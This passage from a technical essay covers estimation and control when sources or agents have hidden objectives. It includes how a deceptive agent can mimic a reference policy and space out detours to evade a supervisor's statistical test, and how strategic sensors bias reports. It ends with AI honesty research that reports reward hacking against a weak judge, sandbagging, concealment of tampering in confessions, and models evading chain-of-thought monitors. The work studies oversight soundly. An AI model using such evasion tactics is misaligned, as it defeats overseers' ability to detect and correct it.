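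An agent can hide in this way because its environment is partly random. In one example, an agent moves on a 20-by-20 grid, where each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in another direction otherwise. The supervisor wants the agent to visit a yellow square and then a green one, while the agent wants to reach a red square with probability 0.3. The best deceptive policy copies the reference policy until the agent reaches the yellow square, then heads for the red one, and the agent can blame the change of direction on chance. At the yellow square, the agent tries to move right, an apparent detour, because the reference policy moves down in the region to the right. There the agent can approach the red square without deviating from the reference policy.

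Karabag and colleagues measure resemblance by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ P(path) ln(P(path)/R(path))

The sum runs over all paths an episode could take. P is a path's probability under the agent's actual policy, and R is its probability under the reference policy. The logarithm is positive for paths the agent takes more often than it should and negative for those it takes less often. D is therefore the average evidence of deviation that a supervisor who knows both policies gets from one episode.

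If the episodes are independent, this evidence accumulates. For a test with a fixed miss rate (the share of deceptive agents it fails to flag), the lowest achievable false-alarm rate falls roughly as exp(−nD) over n episodes. Reducing false alarms to 1% requires nD to be about 4.6 (ln 100), which takes about 460 episodes when D = 0.01.

A divergence of 0.01 can reflect a noticeable habit. For example, D is 0.01 when an agent takes a certain detour in 14.5% of episodes and the reference policy would take it in 10%. The formula gives the long-run rate of improvement and omits corrections that matter at this scale. A supervisor who counts detours and accepts a 10% miss rate actually needs between 650 and 700 episodes to reduce the false alarm rate to 1%.

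An agent can get away with more detours in total by making them less often. If it halves its excess detours, from 4.5% of episodes to 2.25%, D falls to about 0.0026 and the formula gives about 1,740 episodes instead of 460. The agent then makes about 39 extra detours before the test reaches the 1% mark, compared with about 21 at the higher rate. If the agent needs only one success, a test that takes hundreds of episodes may come too late.

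If the agent does something that the reference policy never does, D is infinite and the supervisor can detect the deviation from a single observation of it. If the reference policy already reaches the agent's target as often as the agent wants, the agent can follow that policy exactly, and D is zero. No amount of observation will then reveal the hidden goal, just as no residual reveals a falsification of the form Hc.

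Between these extremes, how easily a supervisor can detect deception depends largely on how often honest behaviour reaches the agent's target. In the large grid, the reference policy reaches the red square with a probability of only 0.00003, and the best deceptive policy has a D of 2.975, which a supervisor could detect within a few episodes. When Karabag and colleagues tried a less restrictive reference policy that reaches the red square with probability 0.007, D fell to 0.899. They also give a lower limit on D, which is the divergence that remains if the supervisor records only whether the agent reached its target. This limit is 2.51 for the first reference policy and 0.88 for the second. Under the less restrictive policy, the route therefore added almost no evidence beyond the outcome, and a supervisor who did not record the outcome would have had very little evidence of deception.

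A deceptive agent has better disguises than the most ordinary-looking route. In other simulations, Karabag and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, which match how often the agent takes each action in each state. The simpler methods produced paths that were individually more probable under the reference policy, but less typical of the rare occasions when that policy reaches the target that often. A suspicious supervisor would have to consider such an occasion as the honest explanation for the agent's behavior.

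### The supervisor has the harder calculation

When the reference policy is fixed, the agent's problem is convex, so standard software can find the best deceptive policy efficiently. The supervisor wants a reference policy that accomplishes the supervisor's task and makes even the best deception easy to detect. Karabag and colleagues show that finding such a policy is a nonconvex, NP-hard problem. A search that improves the policy step by step can get stuck where no small change helps, even though a very different policy would be better.

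NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some cases are manageable. One shortcut is to choose the reference policy that is least likely to reach the agent's target while still doing the supervisor's task, which requires only a linear program. On a 4-by-4 grid, this shortcut and a more elaborate iterative method both gave a D of 0.150, enough to reduce false alarms to 1% in roughly 30 episodes. The iterative method is not guaranteed to converge, and the shortcut can miss the best policy. In a four-state example, the shortcut gave a D of 1.22 when 1.30 was possible. The loss can be much larger elsewhere, because the shortcut does not account for what the agent must do on the way to its target.

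Both methods also require the supervisor to specify the agent's hidden goal in advance. A reference policy designed to expose an agent heading for the red square may make it easy for an agent to head somewhere else undetected.

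## What can be learned from a source that has its own objective?

The theorems about falsified sensors cover an attacker who may send anything. Against such an attacker, a single sensor that might be false is worthless, because the estimator can neither detect nor correct its falsifications. But a source with a known motive is easier to deal with, because the motive limits what it would want to send. For example, a shopkeeper who wants a navigation app to send more drivers past the shop may misreport travel times nearby, but has no reason to send random numbers. An app that accounts for this motive can still learn something from the report.

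Suppose the source knows the state x, a single number, and sends a message about it. The estimator's objective is an estimate x̂ close to x, while the source's objective is an x̂ close to x + θ, where θ is the source's *bias*.

### Cheap talk

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied messages that do not themselves affect the source's payoff, which economists call *cheap talk*. They showed that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy, the source divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state is in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a corrected one, so the theorem still stands.

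Exact reports are unstable. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both parties know that the source wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the estimator takes reports at face value, the source adds 0.1. If the estimator then subtracts 0.1, the source adds 0.2, and so on. Coarse reports stop this escalation because they leave the source no way to exaggerate slightly.

In this example, the source says "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The best estimates are the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.15 and 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the source would like an estimate of 0.4, halfway between those two estimates, so it has no preference between the words. When x is 0.2, it would like an estimate of 0.3. Saying "high" would produce an estimate 0.35 above that, whereas saying "low" produces one only 0.15 below, so the source truthfully says "low".

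A uniform variable on an interval of length L has variance L²/12, so the estimator's average squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no message it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so a message of one of two words removes 63% of the error.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives the rule for larger numbers of intervals in a mirror image of this example, in which the receiver wants the higher value. Neighbouring intervals differ in length by four times the bias. When the source wants to exaggerate upwards, higher intervals are longer, so its reports are vaguest about high states. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, so two is the maximum. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals and an error of about 0.003. Two intervals require a bias below 0.25. At or above that level, the source would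 say "high" whatever the state, so the receiver learns nothing from the message.

Reports remain coarse when x is not uniform. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) proves that, for any distribution of a single number x, the estimates that the source can bring about are more than twice the bias θ apart. At the boundary between two reports, the source's preferred estimate, x + θ, is halfway between the estimates that the two reports produce. The lower estimate is below x, so it is more than θ below the halfway point, and the gap between the two estimates is more than 2θ.

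When the state has several variables, a source can reveal one fully and say nothing about another. In an example from Sarıtaş and colleagues, the state is a point in a unit square, and the source has a bias of 0.3 in the horizontal direction and none in the vertical. In one equilibrium, the source reveals the exact vertical position and nothing about the horizontal one.

Communication is still not guaranteed, because cheap talk always has an *uninformative* or "babbling" equilibrium as well, in which the source's messages are unrelated to the state and the estimator ignores them. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the estimator would learn nothing from the messages and the source can't influence an estimator that ignores them.

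The vagueness also hurts the source. Its average loss in the uniform example is the estimator's error plus the square of the bias, or 0.041 with two intervals. If it could reveal x exactly and be believed, its loss would be only 0.01. The source would therefore benefit if the estimator believed its promise to be honest, but it would then have an incentive to break that promise.

### A sensor with a private bias

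*Estimation with Strategic Sensors* (Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort, 2017) moves the problem into control theory and changes two assumptions. The bias θ is now random, and the estimator knows its distribution but only the sensor knows its value. The sensor also commits to a reporting policy before the estimator responds. When one party commits first and the other responds optimally, the outcome is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

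The state and the bias are Gaussian with a mean of zero. The two parties minimize these costs:

estimator: E[(x − x̂)²]

sensor: E[(x + θ − x̂)²]

The sensor observes x and θ exactly and sends a message of the form

z = α₁x + α₂θ + v

where v is independent noise that the sensor may add. The estimator knows the weights α₁ and α₂, and multiplies z by the covariance of x and z divided by the variance of z. This is the best linear estimate of x, and the Kalman filter weighs its readings in the same way. Farokhi and colleagues prove that against such an estimator, no policy serves the sensor better than a suitably weighted linear one. The scale of the message is irrelevant, since the estimator can undo it, so only the ratio r = α₁/α₂ matters.

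In their first example, x has variance 1 and θ = μx + n, where n is independent of x and also has variance 1. The number μ describes how the bias depends on the state. The sensor adds no noise of its own, and with the weight on θ set to 1 its message is

z = rx + θ = (r + μ)x + n

If s stands for r + μ, the estimator in effect has an ordinary sensor that multiplies x by s and adds noise of variance 1. Its remaining error is 1/(1 + s²). Substituting its estimate into the sensor's cost gives

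(1 + μ)² + 1 − ((1 + 2μ)s² + 2s)/(1 + s²)

The cost is lowest when s² = (1 + 2μ)s + 1. Taking the positive root and subtracting μ gives the ratio that Farokhi and colleagues report:

r = (√((2μ + 1)² + 4) + 1)/2

They do not give the corresponding errors for different values of μ. The last two columns below are arithmetic from their formula.

| μ | Weight on x relative to θ (r) | Net weight on x (s = r + μ) | Estimator's remaining error |
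|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 3.30 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| −1/2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| −2 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The ratio r does not reliably indicate how informative the message is. It is the same for μ = 1 and μ = −2, yet the first message removes 92% of the uncertainty about x and the second only 8%. When μ is negative, θ contains a negative multiple of x, which cancels part of the x that the sensor puts into the message.

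### Why listening pays

An estimator that knows the sensor's policy does no worse on average by using the message, because it can always give the message zero weight. Farokhi and colleagues also prove that in this equilibrium a single-number message always puts some weight on x and some on θ. A message unrelated to x would not affect the estimate, so the sensor has to include some information about x to get any of its bias into the estimate.

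The case μ = 0, where the bias is unrelated to the state, shows the trade-off. These figures are again arithmetic:

| Message | Estimator's error | Sensor's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| x | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| x + θ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.62x + θ | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The sensor wants the estimator to believe x + θ, where x is the true state and θ is the sensor's bias, but it does better by sending a message that gives x more weight than θ. If it reported x + θ, the estimator would halve the number, knowing that half the message's variance is bias. The estimator discounts the message less when x has more weight. In equilibrium the estimate is 0.72x + 0.45θ, so a bias of 1 moves it by 0.45.

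The benefit depends on the estimator discounting the message. An estimator that treated the message as x itself would receive x + θ and have an error of 1, no better than ignoring the sensor. At μ = −2, the same estimator would have an error of 5.

### Why total opposition ends in silence

At μ = −1 the sensor wants the estimate to equal n, which has nothing to do with x. Farokhi and colleagues describe the two parties' objectives there as completely different, but note that the message still contains significant information. The objectives are different without being opposed. The sensor would rather reveal nothing about x, because any trace of x in the estimate moves it away from n, but it has to reveal some of x to get n into the estimate at all.

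Without n, the sensor no longer has this reason to reveal x. If θ is exactly μx, the sensor wants the estimate to be (1 + μ)x. A more accurate estimate lowers its cost if μ is above −1/2, so it reveals everything, and raises its cost if μ is below −1/2, so it reveals nothing. At μ = −2, for instance, the sensor wants the estimate to be −x, but anything the estimator learns about x moves the estimate towards x. The theorem that the sensor always reveals some information does not cover this case, because it requires the bias to have a part that x does not determine.

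When the source's and estimator's objectives are completely opposed, any gain for the source is a loss for the estimator. Sarıtaş and colleagues point out that such a game has an equilibrium in which the source conveys nothing and the estimator relies on what it already knew. No more informative outcome is possible, because the source can always keep the estimator's error at its prior level by saying nothing, and would do so rather than send a message that helped.

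### An honest but noisy second channel

Farokhi and colleagues also give the estimator a *side channel*, which is a noisy but honest measurement of x. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and μ is still 0. The error would be 0.50 with the side channel alone and 0.28 with the strategic sensor alone. With both, the sensor's best policy has r = 2, and the error falls to 1/6, or about 0.17.

If the sensor had kept its old ratio of 1.62, combining its message with the side channel would have reduced the error to 0.22. The rest of the improvement comes from the sensor becoming more truthful. An estimator that already has some information about x gives less weight to a heavily biased message, so the sensor has to send a more accurate one to keep its influence.

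This works even if the sensor can't see the honest reading, as long as it knows that the side channel exists and how noisy it is. Farokhi and colleagues show that seeing the reading gives the sensor no advantage, because the estimator can subtract whatever part of the message repeats it. An operator can therefore encrypt the side channel or keep it somewhere the sensor can't reach.

### Reports about a moving state

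The same approach works when x changes over time. Farokhi and colleagues let both the state and the bias evolve by linear equations with independent random disturbances. At each step, the earlier messages act like a side channel, giving the estimator some information about the present. There is an equilibrium in which the sensor's policy is *memoryless*, meaning that each message depends only on the current x and θ, plus possibly some fresh noise.

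The estimator responds with a Kalman filter that includes the bias in the state and estimates it together with x. In the cart example, adding a constant offset to the state did not make the offset recoverable. The bias may not be recoverable here either, but the filter starts from a known distribution for it, which determines how the filter divides each message between bias and x.

This result assumes that both parties are *myopic*, each caring only about the estimate at the current step. Farokhi and colleagues justify this assumption partly by noting that a Kalman filter also minimizes its error one step at a time. The assumption is less plausible for the sensor. A sensor might give up some influence now to have more when it matters, and it will certainly care about later steps if someone uses the estimate to steer the system.

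*Feedback Control Using a Strategic Sensor* (Farokhi, 2019) drops the assumption of myopia. An operator controls a system using a sensor's messages, and each tries to minimize its total cost over the whole period. Linear messages and a Kalman filter still form an equilibrium, but only if a set of nonlinear equations has a solution. The paper does not prove that a solution exists in general, so the existence result from the myopic case does not carry over. The simpler of its two methods for finding a solution is not guaranteed to converge.

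In Farokhi's example, wind pushes a robot across a flat surface for ten steps. The operator tries to keep the robot near a safe point, but the sensor's objective is to make it follow a secret path that leads away to where an adversary could capture it. An operator who trusts the sensor steers the robot closely along the secret path. An operator who accounts for the sensor's objective keeps the robot much nearer the safe point, but at 6.25 times the cost of operating with an honest sensor.

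### Adding strategic sensors

Adding strategic sources can make an estimate worse, whereas adding honest sensors improves it. Farokhi and colleagues give an example in which N drivers report the travel time on a road to an app. Each driver knows x, the true deviation from the average travel time, and has a private bias that is independent of x and of the other drivers' biases. All the drivers report at once, using linear policies, and the app's estimate depends only on the average report. In the equilibrium Farokhi and colleagues construct, the app's error rises with N until the reports are almost useless.

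This happens because averaging divides each driver's bias by N, so each driver multiplies their bias by N to compensate. A driver who did this alone would get the shift they wanted. When all of them do it, the average shifts by the sum of all N original biases, and the app discounts it accordingly.

The error falls with N if the drivers *herd*, meaning that each assumes the others will copy whatever policy it adopts. A driver who exaggerates then expects everyone to exaggerate and the average to lose its influence, so it expects to do better by exaggerating less. As N grows, the drivers' independent biases increasingly cancel out. Herding is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, since a driver who realized that the others would not follow could gain by changing its policy.

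| Number of sensors | Error when each acts alone | Error when they herd | Error when they report in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

The first two columns of errors come from formulas that Farokhi and colleagues give for the traffic example. The last is calculated from their result for sensors that report in sequence, each caring only about the estimate immediately after its own report. Each sensor then treats the earlier messages as a side channel. As with the honest side channel, the more the estimator already knows, the more truthful the next sensor has to be. The weight on x relative to the bias rises from 1.62 for the first sensor to 2.47 for the second and 3.65 for the third.

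Strategic sensors don't always make each other worse. The pessimistic result depends on an estimator that keeps averaging even when one sensor changes its policy. Averaging is optimal at the equilibrium because all the policies are the same. But if one driver multiplied the bias tenfold, a better estimator would give that driver's report less weight, and the driver wouldn't benefit from the amplification. By the same arithmetic, when two sensors report simultaneously and the estimator weights each message according to its sender's policy, each sensor's best response is always to be more truthful than the other. No pair of partly biased linear policies is therefore stable. Complete honesty is stable because a sensor can't move the estimate once the other has revealed x exactly.

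Sarıtaş and colleagues cite similar results from economics for sources whose biases are known. If two sources report at the same time and both want the estimate to be too high, full revelation is possible, for instance if the estimator adopts the lower report. When one source tells the truth, the other gains nothing by reporting a higher number, and reporting a lower one would reduce the estimate, which it doesn't want. The estimator must know which way the sources lean, and the scheme fails if they collude, since both would gain by exaggerating together.

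The traffic example requires every driver to know how many others are taking part, which Farokhi and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. They also expect the error to be larger if drivers can use nonlinear policies.

### When the estimator misjudges the bias

All these equilibria assume that the estimator knows the distribution of the bias, which it uses to decide how much to discount a message. The guarantee that listening to the sensor helps depends on this knowledge. In the example with μ = 0, suppose that the bias has an average of 2 but the estimator still believes that the average is zero. Its estimates are then too high by 0.89 on average, and the squared error rises from 0.28 to 1.08, which is worse than if the estimator had ignored the sensor.

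Knowing more about the bias therefore helps the estimator. If it learned the value of θ, it could subtract θ from the message 1.62x + θ and recover x exactly. Sarıtaş and colleagues prove that a source with a constant, known bias reveals everything if it can commit to a policy. Because the estimate is correct on average, the bias adds the same amount to the source's loss under every policy, so the source can reduce its loss only by reducing the estimator's error. In the Gaussian model, a committed sensor is not fully honest because its bias varies and the estimator can't see it.

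### When the source can't commit

Commitment, meaning that the sensor keeps to its announced policy, is a strong assumption. It suits a device whose software determines its reports and can't be changed without the estimator noticing, but it is a poor fit for a person who decides afresh each time. Farokhi and colleagues defend it by saying that people who contribute to a traffic app know that the app is meant to produce accurate estimates. That explains how a sensor can predict the estimator's response, but not why the sensor would keep to its policy once the estimator had adapted to it.

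A sensor that is free to change its policy will do so. With μ = 0, the estimator expects the message 1.62x + θ and multiplies it by 0.447. The sensor can then send 2.24(x + θ), which makes the estimate exactly x + θ, the value the sensor wants. If the estimator notices and halves its multiplier, the sensor doubles its message. These adjustments never settle, so the linear equilibrium disappears.

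Some information can still get through. Without commitment, the sensor always picks whichever available estimate is closest to x + θ, so its message can reveal at most that sum. This means that the error can't be below 0.50, compared with 0.28 under commitment. A sensor that says only whether x + θ is positive or negative has no reason to lie, and its message leaves an error of 0.68. (Both figures are arithmetic for this example.)

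Repeating the game doesn't recover the information lost to coarse reports. *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria* (2017) shows that with a single state variable and no commitment, the source's reports in the last round are still coarse. If the state is drawn afresh each round, the reports are coarse in every round under mild conditions. With commitment, the source must reveal everything.

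Penalizing a source for stronger signals can help where repetition does not. Sarıtaş and colleagues consider a source with a constant bias that transmits over a noisy channel and incurs a penalty of λ times the signal squared. If the state and the channel noise both have variance 1, an informative linear equilibrium exists for every λ between 0 and 1, even without commitment. The estimator's error is √λ, however large the bias. At λ = 0.25, for example, the source shifts every message by twice its bias, the estimator corrects for the shift, and the penalty stops the source from exaggerating further.

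The source is penalized for this exaggeration even though it gains nothing from it, and at λ = 0.25 a source with a bias above 0.5 would be better off in the uninformative equilibrium. At λ = 1 or more, the penalty on transmission is so large that silence is the only equilibrium. Here the penalty for lying is a by-product of the transmitter's power supply, but an overseer could also create one deliberately, through payments or audits.

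## Can the observer make truthful reporting the source's best choice?

An estimator can also move first. It announces how it will turn reports into estimates, and the source then chooses its reports knowing that rule. Sarıtaş, Dán and Sandberg, in *Passive Fault-tolerant Estimation under Strategic Adversarial Bias*, argue that security problems call for this order because designers can't expect to keep an estimation algorithm secret from attackers. In one of their examples, a household with solar panels underreports its voltage so that it can sell more power to the grid.

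### Committing to a rule

In the earlier cheap-talk example, where x lay between 0 and 1 and the source's bias was 0.1, the best equilibrium had two estimates, 0.15 and 0.65, and an average squared error of 0.031. An estimator that commits first to two estimates does best with 0.26 and 0.74. The source picks whichever is closer to x + 0.1, which is the lower one when x is below 0.4.

Both estimates are higher than the interval midpoints, 0.2 and 0.7, which would be the best estimates given what the source's choice reveals. The estimator accepts this bias because higher estimates make exaggeration less attractive. The boundary between the two reports moves from 0.3 to 0.4, the intervals become more equal, and the error falls to 0.026. This works only if the estimator commits to the higher estimates. If it switched to 0.2 and 0.7, the source would move the boundary to 0.35, and further adjustments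 would lead back to 0.15 and 0.65.

Offering more estimates helps both parties. Without commitment, the estimator could offer at most two at this bias, but with commitment it can offer any number. The formulas from Sarıtaş and colleagues imply that, as the number of estimates grows, the rule approaches accepting any report up to 0.9 at face value and treating higher reports as 0.9. The table compares this limiting rule with the other two arrangements.

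| Who commits | Estimator's error | Source's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Estimator | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Source | 0 | 0.010 |

When the estimator commits, communication also continues until the bias reaches 0.5, instead of 0.25. But commitment does not make the source truthful. For any x below 0.8, the source gets exactly the inflated estimate it wants, and the estimator accepts an error of 0.1 in exchange for fine detail.

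The estimator gains much less if it doesn't know the bias. If it knows only that the bias is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, its best pair of estimates is 5/12 and 7/12, and the error is 0.076, compared with 0.083 for ignoring the source. With two estimates to choose from, a source whose bias is smaller than about 0.41 would rather the estimator knew its bias.

### A penalty for false reports

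In these games a false report costs the source nothing. Suppose instead that an auditor checks the report r against the true state x with probability π, and charges the source λ times the squared difference. If the estimator takes the report at face value, the source's expected cost is

(x + θ − r)² + πλ(r − x)²

Writing s for the shift r − x turns this into (θ − s)² + πλs². The cost is lowest when θ − s = πλs, so the source shifts its report by

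s = θ/(1 + πλ)

With a bias of θ = 1, an audit probability of π = 0.1 and λ = 90, the shift is 0.1. If an audit is impossible, π is zero and the shift equals the full bias of 1, however large the penalty.

Only the product πλ matters, so an overseer can audit less often if it raises the penalty, up to what the source can pay. The squared penalty never removes the shift completely, because it is tiny for small lies. A penalty proportional to the size of the lie can remove it. If the overseer charges 20 times |r − x| in the same example, the first small exaggeration costs the source as much as it gains, and the best report is exactly x.

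An estimator that knows θ can also recover the truth under the squared penalty by announcing that it will subtract θ/(πλ), or 1/9 in this example, from every report. The source takes the subtraction into account and reports 1/9 above the true value, so the estimate is correct. With no audits, the source would add back whatever the estimator subtracted.

The auditor also has to carry out the checks it promises. *A Reputation-Based Contract for Repeated Crowdsensing with Costly Verification* (Dobakhshari, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2016) models an operator who pays a sensor for its work and can verify that work at a cost. An unverified sensor would do nothing and claim the maximum effort. If each party always takes the same action, then in the only equilibrium the sensor lies and does no work, and the operator neither verifies nor pays. An operator who could count on honesty would save money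 by skipping the checks, and the sensor would then have no reason to be honest.

Random checks avoid this problem, and fewer are needed if the sensor's pay depends on its verified record. Dobakhshari and colleagues note that such a reputation system reduces verification but can't replace it. The system also requires higher payments, which may leave the operator worse off overall. Their checks cover how much work the sensor did (for instance, how many measurements it took), not whether the measured values are right.

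### Paying for measurements

Many sensor owners don't care what the final estimate is. The owner of a phone that reports air quality, for example, cares about the payment and the battery. Dobakhshari, Li and Gupta, in *An Incentive-Based Approach to Distributed Estimation with Strategic Sensors*, point out that a fixed fee gives such an owner no reason to make an effort, and that a fee based on claimed accuracy encourages exaggeration. They propose a fee that falls as the squared distance grows between the sensor's estimate and that of a *loyal* sensor, which always reports honestly but may be noisy. Prior knowledge of the state can replace the loyal sensor.

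This contract gives the sensor an incentive to match the loyal sensor's estimate, which may differ from its own. Suppose the state has mean 0 and variance 1, and both sensors have noise of variance 1. Each sensor's best estimate is half its reading. A sensor that reads 2 estimates the state as 1, so it expects the loyal sensor to read 1 and report 0.5 on average. Its best report is between 0.5 and 1, depending on how the fee compares with its own cost of falsifying. The estimator knows this calculation and can scale the report back up. Dobakhshari and colleagues show that the sensor reports its estimate unaltered only in the limit where prior knowledge of the state becomes useless.

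The first version of the fee also rewards the sensor for claiming a low error variance. The sensor responds by understating its variance, and the best contract gives the claim no weight. The estimator can work out the sensor's accuracy from the incentives it has set. Under the best contract, the paid sensor makes more effort when the loyal sensor is noisier.

An estimator that doesn't know which of several sensors is loyal can pay each one according to how close its report is to the average of the others' reports. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium when prior knowledge is negligible, but this kind of scheme rewards agreement. Dobakhshari, Naghizadeh and colleagues note that in existing schemes that score people against their peers, the truthful equilibrium may not be the one that pays participants the most.

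### An adversary for whom lying is costly

A source that only wants the estimate to be wrong conveys no information in cheap talk. Chen, Gupta and Huang show in *Minimum Variance Unbiased Estimation in the Presence of an Adversary* that a penalty for falsification changes this. In their model, one loyal and one adversarial sensor measure the same unknown number with noise of variance σ². The adversary maximizes the squared distance between the estimator's final estimate and the adversary's own estimate, minus β times the square of its falsification.

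The estimator announces the weight w it will give the adversary's report, and gives the remaining 1 − w to the loyal sensor. A falsification of size ε moves the estimate by wε, so the adversary gains w²ε² and incurs a penalty of βε². If w² is below β, the penalty exceeds the gain, and an adversary that can't see the loyal reading does best by reporting honestly. At β = 0.2 the estimator can set w just under 0.447, and the variance of its estimate is 0.51σ². Two honest sensors would give 0.5σ², and the loyal sensor alone would give σ².

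An adversary that sees the loyal reading knows which way the estimate is already off and can push it further that way. The estimator must then reduce w to 0.28, and the variance rises to 0.76σ². In Farokhi and colleagues' game, by contrast, the strategic sensor gained no advantage from seeing the honest side channel. Chen and colleagues prove that for any positive β, using the adversary's report is better than discarding it.

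This guarantee depends on knowing the cost β. If β is really 0.15 but the estimator sets w as though it were 0.2, the adversary gains more than it loses from every increase in the falsification, and the error is unbounded. The cost may be physical, such as the work of tampering with a meter, but an overseer that wants to impose it as a fine must know what the sensor really measured.

### Rewarding confessions

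A company that trains a language model can attach a reward to the model's reports about itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a *confession*, a second output that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore loses no reward by admitting it. In terms of the derivation, the design penalises false reports and also tries to reduce θ, the source's gain from making one.

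OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those in training. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, that is a share of all cases, so if the model sometimes complied, it failed to confess a larger share of its violations. Most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

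The training used no ground-truth labels, only the reward model's judgement of whether the confession was complete and backed by evidence. To see what happens when that judgement is poor, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions on a task that required sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the trained model admitted nearly every violation.

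Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a calculation in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up by members of the OpenAI team. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, cheating earns more reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so, and the judge then only has to confirm the fault rather than find it. If that evidence convinces the judge more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one.

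In all these experiments, someone could establish what the model had done. A stronger evaluator scored the word-count task, and the designers of the other tests had specified the bad behaviour in advance. Confessions can evidently be more accurate than one would expect from the judge used to train them, but their accuracy has not been measured in cases where nobody can check what the model did.

In a newer training run, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. Barak and colleagues inspected the misses and found that most were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit, a motive that is much harder for a judge to confirm than a wrong answer.

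*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes related work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, although training had not covered that subject. Researchers could use the known answers to the simple questions as the truth during training, but they still had to know about the hidden objectives to score the admissions.

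The main alternative to confessions is to monitor the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When Barak and colleagues compared the two, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although the tests were not designed for confessions. They also warn that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. But written reasoning has also become less dependable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that models in the class of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when instructed to, and called for auditing methods that go beyond these monitors.

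### When the auditor is wrong

Training rewards the report that the auditor believes, and the auditor may be mistaken. Suppose that an auditor believes the state to be x + d and charges λ(r − x − d)². The source's best shift is then

s = (θ + πλd)/(1 + πλ)

With θ = 1, πλ = 9 and d = 0.5, the shift is 0.55. Making the penalty eleven times larger reduces it to 0.505, because a stronger incentive brings the report closer to the auditor's belief. This harm comes from auditor errors that the source can predict. Random errors that average zero don't cause it, because the source can't predict them and they add the same amount to its expected penalty whatever it reports.

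Readers discussing Barak and colleagues' post objected that a model trained to confess might learn to act as a human simulator rather than a direct translator of what it knows. It would then report what a person would conclude from the evidence that is easy to check. One reader gave the example of a model that has tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding the model's explanation and marking the confession down. The model would do better to confess to a few trivial faults and not mention the tampering.

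The team replied that it was heavily penalizing undisclosed tampering and exploring ways to strengthen the judge, such as giving it more computing time than the model. In the reader's example, the penalty for concealment would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession. That is possible, but no penalty is large enough if concealment has no chance of being noticed. The team's better argument is that a model can usually prove that it cheated, whereas to lie successfully it has to predict which false statements the judge will accept. Confessing is therefore safer unless the model's predictions are very good.

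This is a good answer for blatant cheating, where a judge can confirm the fault once someone has pointed it out. It is much weaker when the model falsely reports that nothing is wrong, because checking that claim is as hard as checking the original answer. Another participant suggested setting tasks with subtle opportunities to cheat that the trainers know about in advance, so that they can reward the model for disclosing them. The trainers could then check the model's reports during training, but this would help in deployment only if the model also disclosed cheats they didn't know about and didn't learn to recognise the planted ones.

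### Telling the model how the evaluator errs

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the feedback is flawed and tell the model about the flaws. They label each training example with a description of the evaluator that gave the feedback. After training, users supply a label describing a better evaluator than any in the training data. In the notation above, the model learns how the rewarded report varies with d, and users then ask for the report for d = 0.

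In the first of two experiments, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political articles labeled with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested it with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. In the second experiment, a Qwen model of similar size judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model could earn a reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and the label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The test label described a stricter evaluator than any in training. One control group had no labels, and another had randomly assigned labels.

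| Model | Even-handedness | False-positive rate on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

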